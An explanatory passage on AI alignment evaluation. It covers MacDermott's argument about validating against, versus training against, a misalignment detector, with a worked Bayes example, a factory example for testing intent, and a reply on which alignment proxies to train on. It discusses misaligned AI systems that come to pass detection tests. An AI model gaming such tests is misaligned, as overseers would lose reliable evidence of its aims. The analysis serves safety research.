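Developers could instead train without the test and use it only to decide which systems to keep. Matt MacDermott, one of Ward's co-authors, argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025) that this differs from training against the test. He compares the problem to looking for a French speaker. If you ask passers-by to translate a French phrase, the first to succeed will probably speak French, but if you announce a million-pound prize for saying a particular phrase in French, the first passer-by will look up the translation.

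In his main example, 90 per cent of the systems that developers train are misaligned, and 90 per cent of aligned systems pass the test. If 90 per cent of misaligned systems fail it, then half of the systems that pass are aligned:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

This is much better than the original 10 per cent. But only 18 per cent of systems pass, so the developers would have to train five or six on average to get one that passes. The benefit also depends on how many systems are aligned to begin with. MacDermott accepts that if only 1 per cent are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a system that passes has a 2 per cent chance of being aligned.

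Testing a program in new situations isn't enough if every test uses the same definition of intent. A program that has learned to waste electricity would pass in a hundred unfamiliar factories if we always compared the night shift with doing nothing. A better test would offer an option that never came up in training, such as a quiet machine that costs slightly less to run than the noisy one. A program that aims only for profit would choose the quiet machine, while one that aims to keep the rival awake might pay extra for the noisy one.

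A reply to MacDermott, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some signs of alignment are better used in training and others are better held back for evaluation, because developers need to measure the result with something they haven't trained on. For harm and intention, this suggests putting the measure of harm into the training objective and using the tests of intention only to evaluate the trained agent. The tests could then identify agents that would benefit from a mistake in the harm measure. They would become less informative with use, however, because each time developers change their training in response to a failed test, they select slightly for systems that can pass.
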